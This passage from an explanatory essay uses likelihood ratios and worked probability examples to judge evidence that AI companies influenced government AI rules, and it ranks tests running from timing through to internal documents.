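The phrase raises the probability of influence only from 50% to 67%, because officials who had already made up their minds might also borrow it. The memo raises the probability to about 98%, because officials would hardly ever write such a memo if the estimate hadn't mattered.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If experience suggests that only one such letter in ten changes anything, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The phrase then raises the probability of influence to only 18%, and the memo raises it to 82%.

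Failing to find a memo is weaker evidence than finding one. Under these figures, 60% of influential letters would leave no memo, compared with 99% of other letters. A complete search that found nothing would therefore lower even odds of influence to roughly 3 to 5. If the files are classified and nobody has searched them, the lack of a known memo shouldn't change the odds.

A likelihood ratio also depends on the rival explanation. The company and the government both chose 60, which would be surprising if each had picked the number independently, but not if an official had told the company the number in February. The match is therefore strong evidence against coincidence but almost no evidence against a leak.

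#### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the rule also came out within three months of the letter, and this timing has a likelihood ratio of 2 as well. Multiplying 2 by 2 to get odds of 4 to 1 is correct only if, under each explanation, seeing one clue doesn't make the other more likely.

Two clues may not be independent if they share a common cause. Suppose that each clue has an 80% chance of appearing if the company influenced the rule, independently of the other. Suppose also that, without influence, there is an even chance that a strong Chinese model had just come out and prompted both the company's letter and the government's rule. Each clue then has a 70% chance of appearing if the model had come out, because company and government were reacting to the same news in the same week, and a 10% chance if it hadn't. The average is 40%, so each clue by itself is twice as likely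 with influence as without it. The chance of seeing both clues is 64% with influence and 25% without it (half of 49% plus half of 1%). The pair is therefore about 2.6 times as likely with influence, rather than the 4 times that multiplying the two ratios would give.

More clues of this kind add little. Three would give odds of about 3 to 1, whereas multiplying their odds as if they were independent would give 8 to 1. Ten would give less than 8 to 1, whereas multiplying would give 1,024 to 1. A long list of meetings, echoed phrases and convenient dates can therefore look like overwhelming evidence of influence even when a single news event explains most of it.

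Copying also reduces how much new evidence each source adds. If a speechwriter takes a company's phrase and the press office repeats it in a fact sheet, the fact sheet adds almost no evidence about where the phrase came from. Several newspaper stories that rely on one anonymous official should count as roughly one story. The safest clues to combine are those with separate origins, such as a dated government draft and a letter from the company's files.

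### From timing to internal documents

The five most useful tests differ mainly in how many rival explanations they can rule out. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can exclude | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: the request came before the decision | Requests that came too late to matter | A common cause, or a tip-off from an official |
| Distinctive request: the policy contains something unusual that the company asked for | Most coincidences | A shared source, or a tip-off |
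| Costly disagreement: officials reversed a position they had defended, or a company gave up something valuable to hold its own | Officials who already agreed, or companies that only said what officials wanted to hear | Other pressures that arrived at the same time |
| Change between drafts: the text moved towards the request after officials received it | Decisions that officials had made before the request | Bargaining inside the government |
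| Internal documents that name the source | Most rivals, if the documents record why officials changed course | Officials who cite a company to justify a decision they had already made |

Timing is weak support for influence but can disprove it completely, so a researcher should check dates first.

A distinctive request is usually better evidence of influence than timing, because many companies write to the government each month but few ask for the same unusual detail, such as the development-schedule test in the House bill on model copying. A disagreement that involves a sacrifice is generally stronger evidence still, because it gives some idea of P₀.

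Drafts give a more precise idea of P₀ because they show what officials intended at a known date. That makes the cut in early access from 90 days to 30 in the June 2026 order useful evidence, but drafts alone can't show who asked for a change or why officials accepted it.

Internal documents can show which parts of a government's reasoning came from companies. The European Commission's papers behind von der Leyen's AI forecast named the executives it had relied on, which phrase-matching could not have established. The best evidence would be a note, written before the decision, that recorded what officials had planned, what the company told them and what they changed as a result. Such notes on national security policy are often classified, and US agencies can generally keep classified records closed for 25 years.

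The order isn't rigid. A mistake copied from a company's letter, such as a wrong figure that appears nowhere else, would be stronger evidence of influence than a vague change between two drafts. An internal document that lists a company among 40 organisations consulted would be weaker than both.

The NSA's plans for cryptography research may soon allow a stronger test of company influence than timing or vocabulary. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work and a requirement that it see significant findings first. It has already shared these proposals with AI companies, so they have a version that predates their responses. If the final rules are narrower, researchers could compare the two versions with the companies' comments to see which changes the companies had requested. They would still need the NSA's notes to tell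 whether it made those changes because the companies asked.
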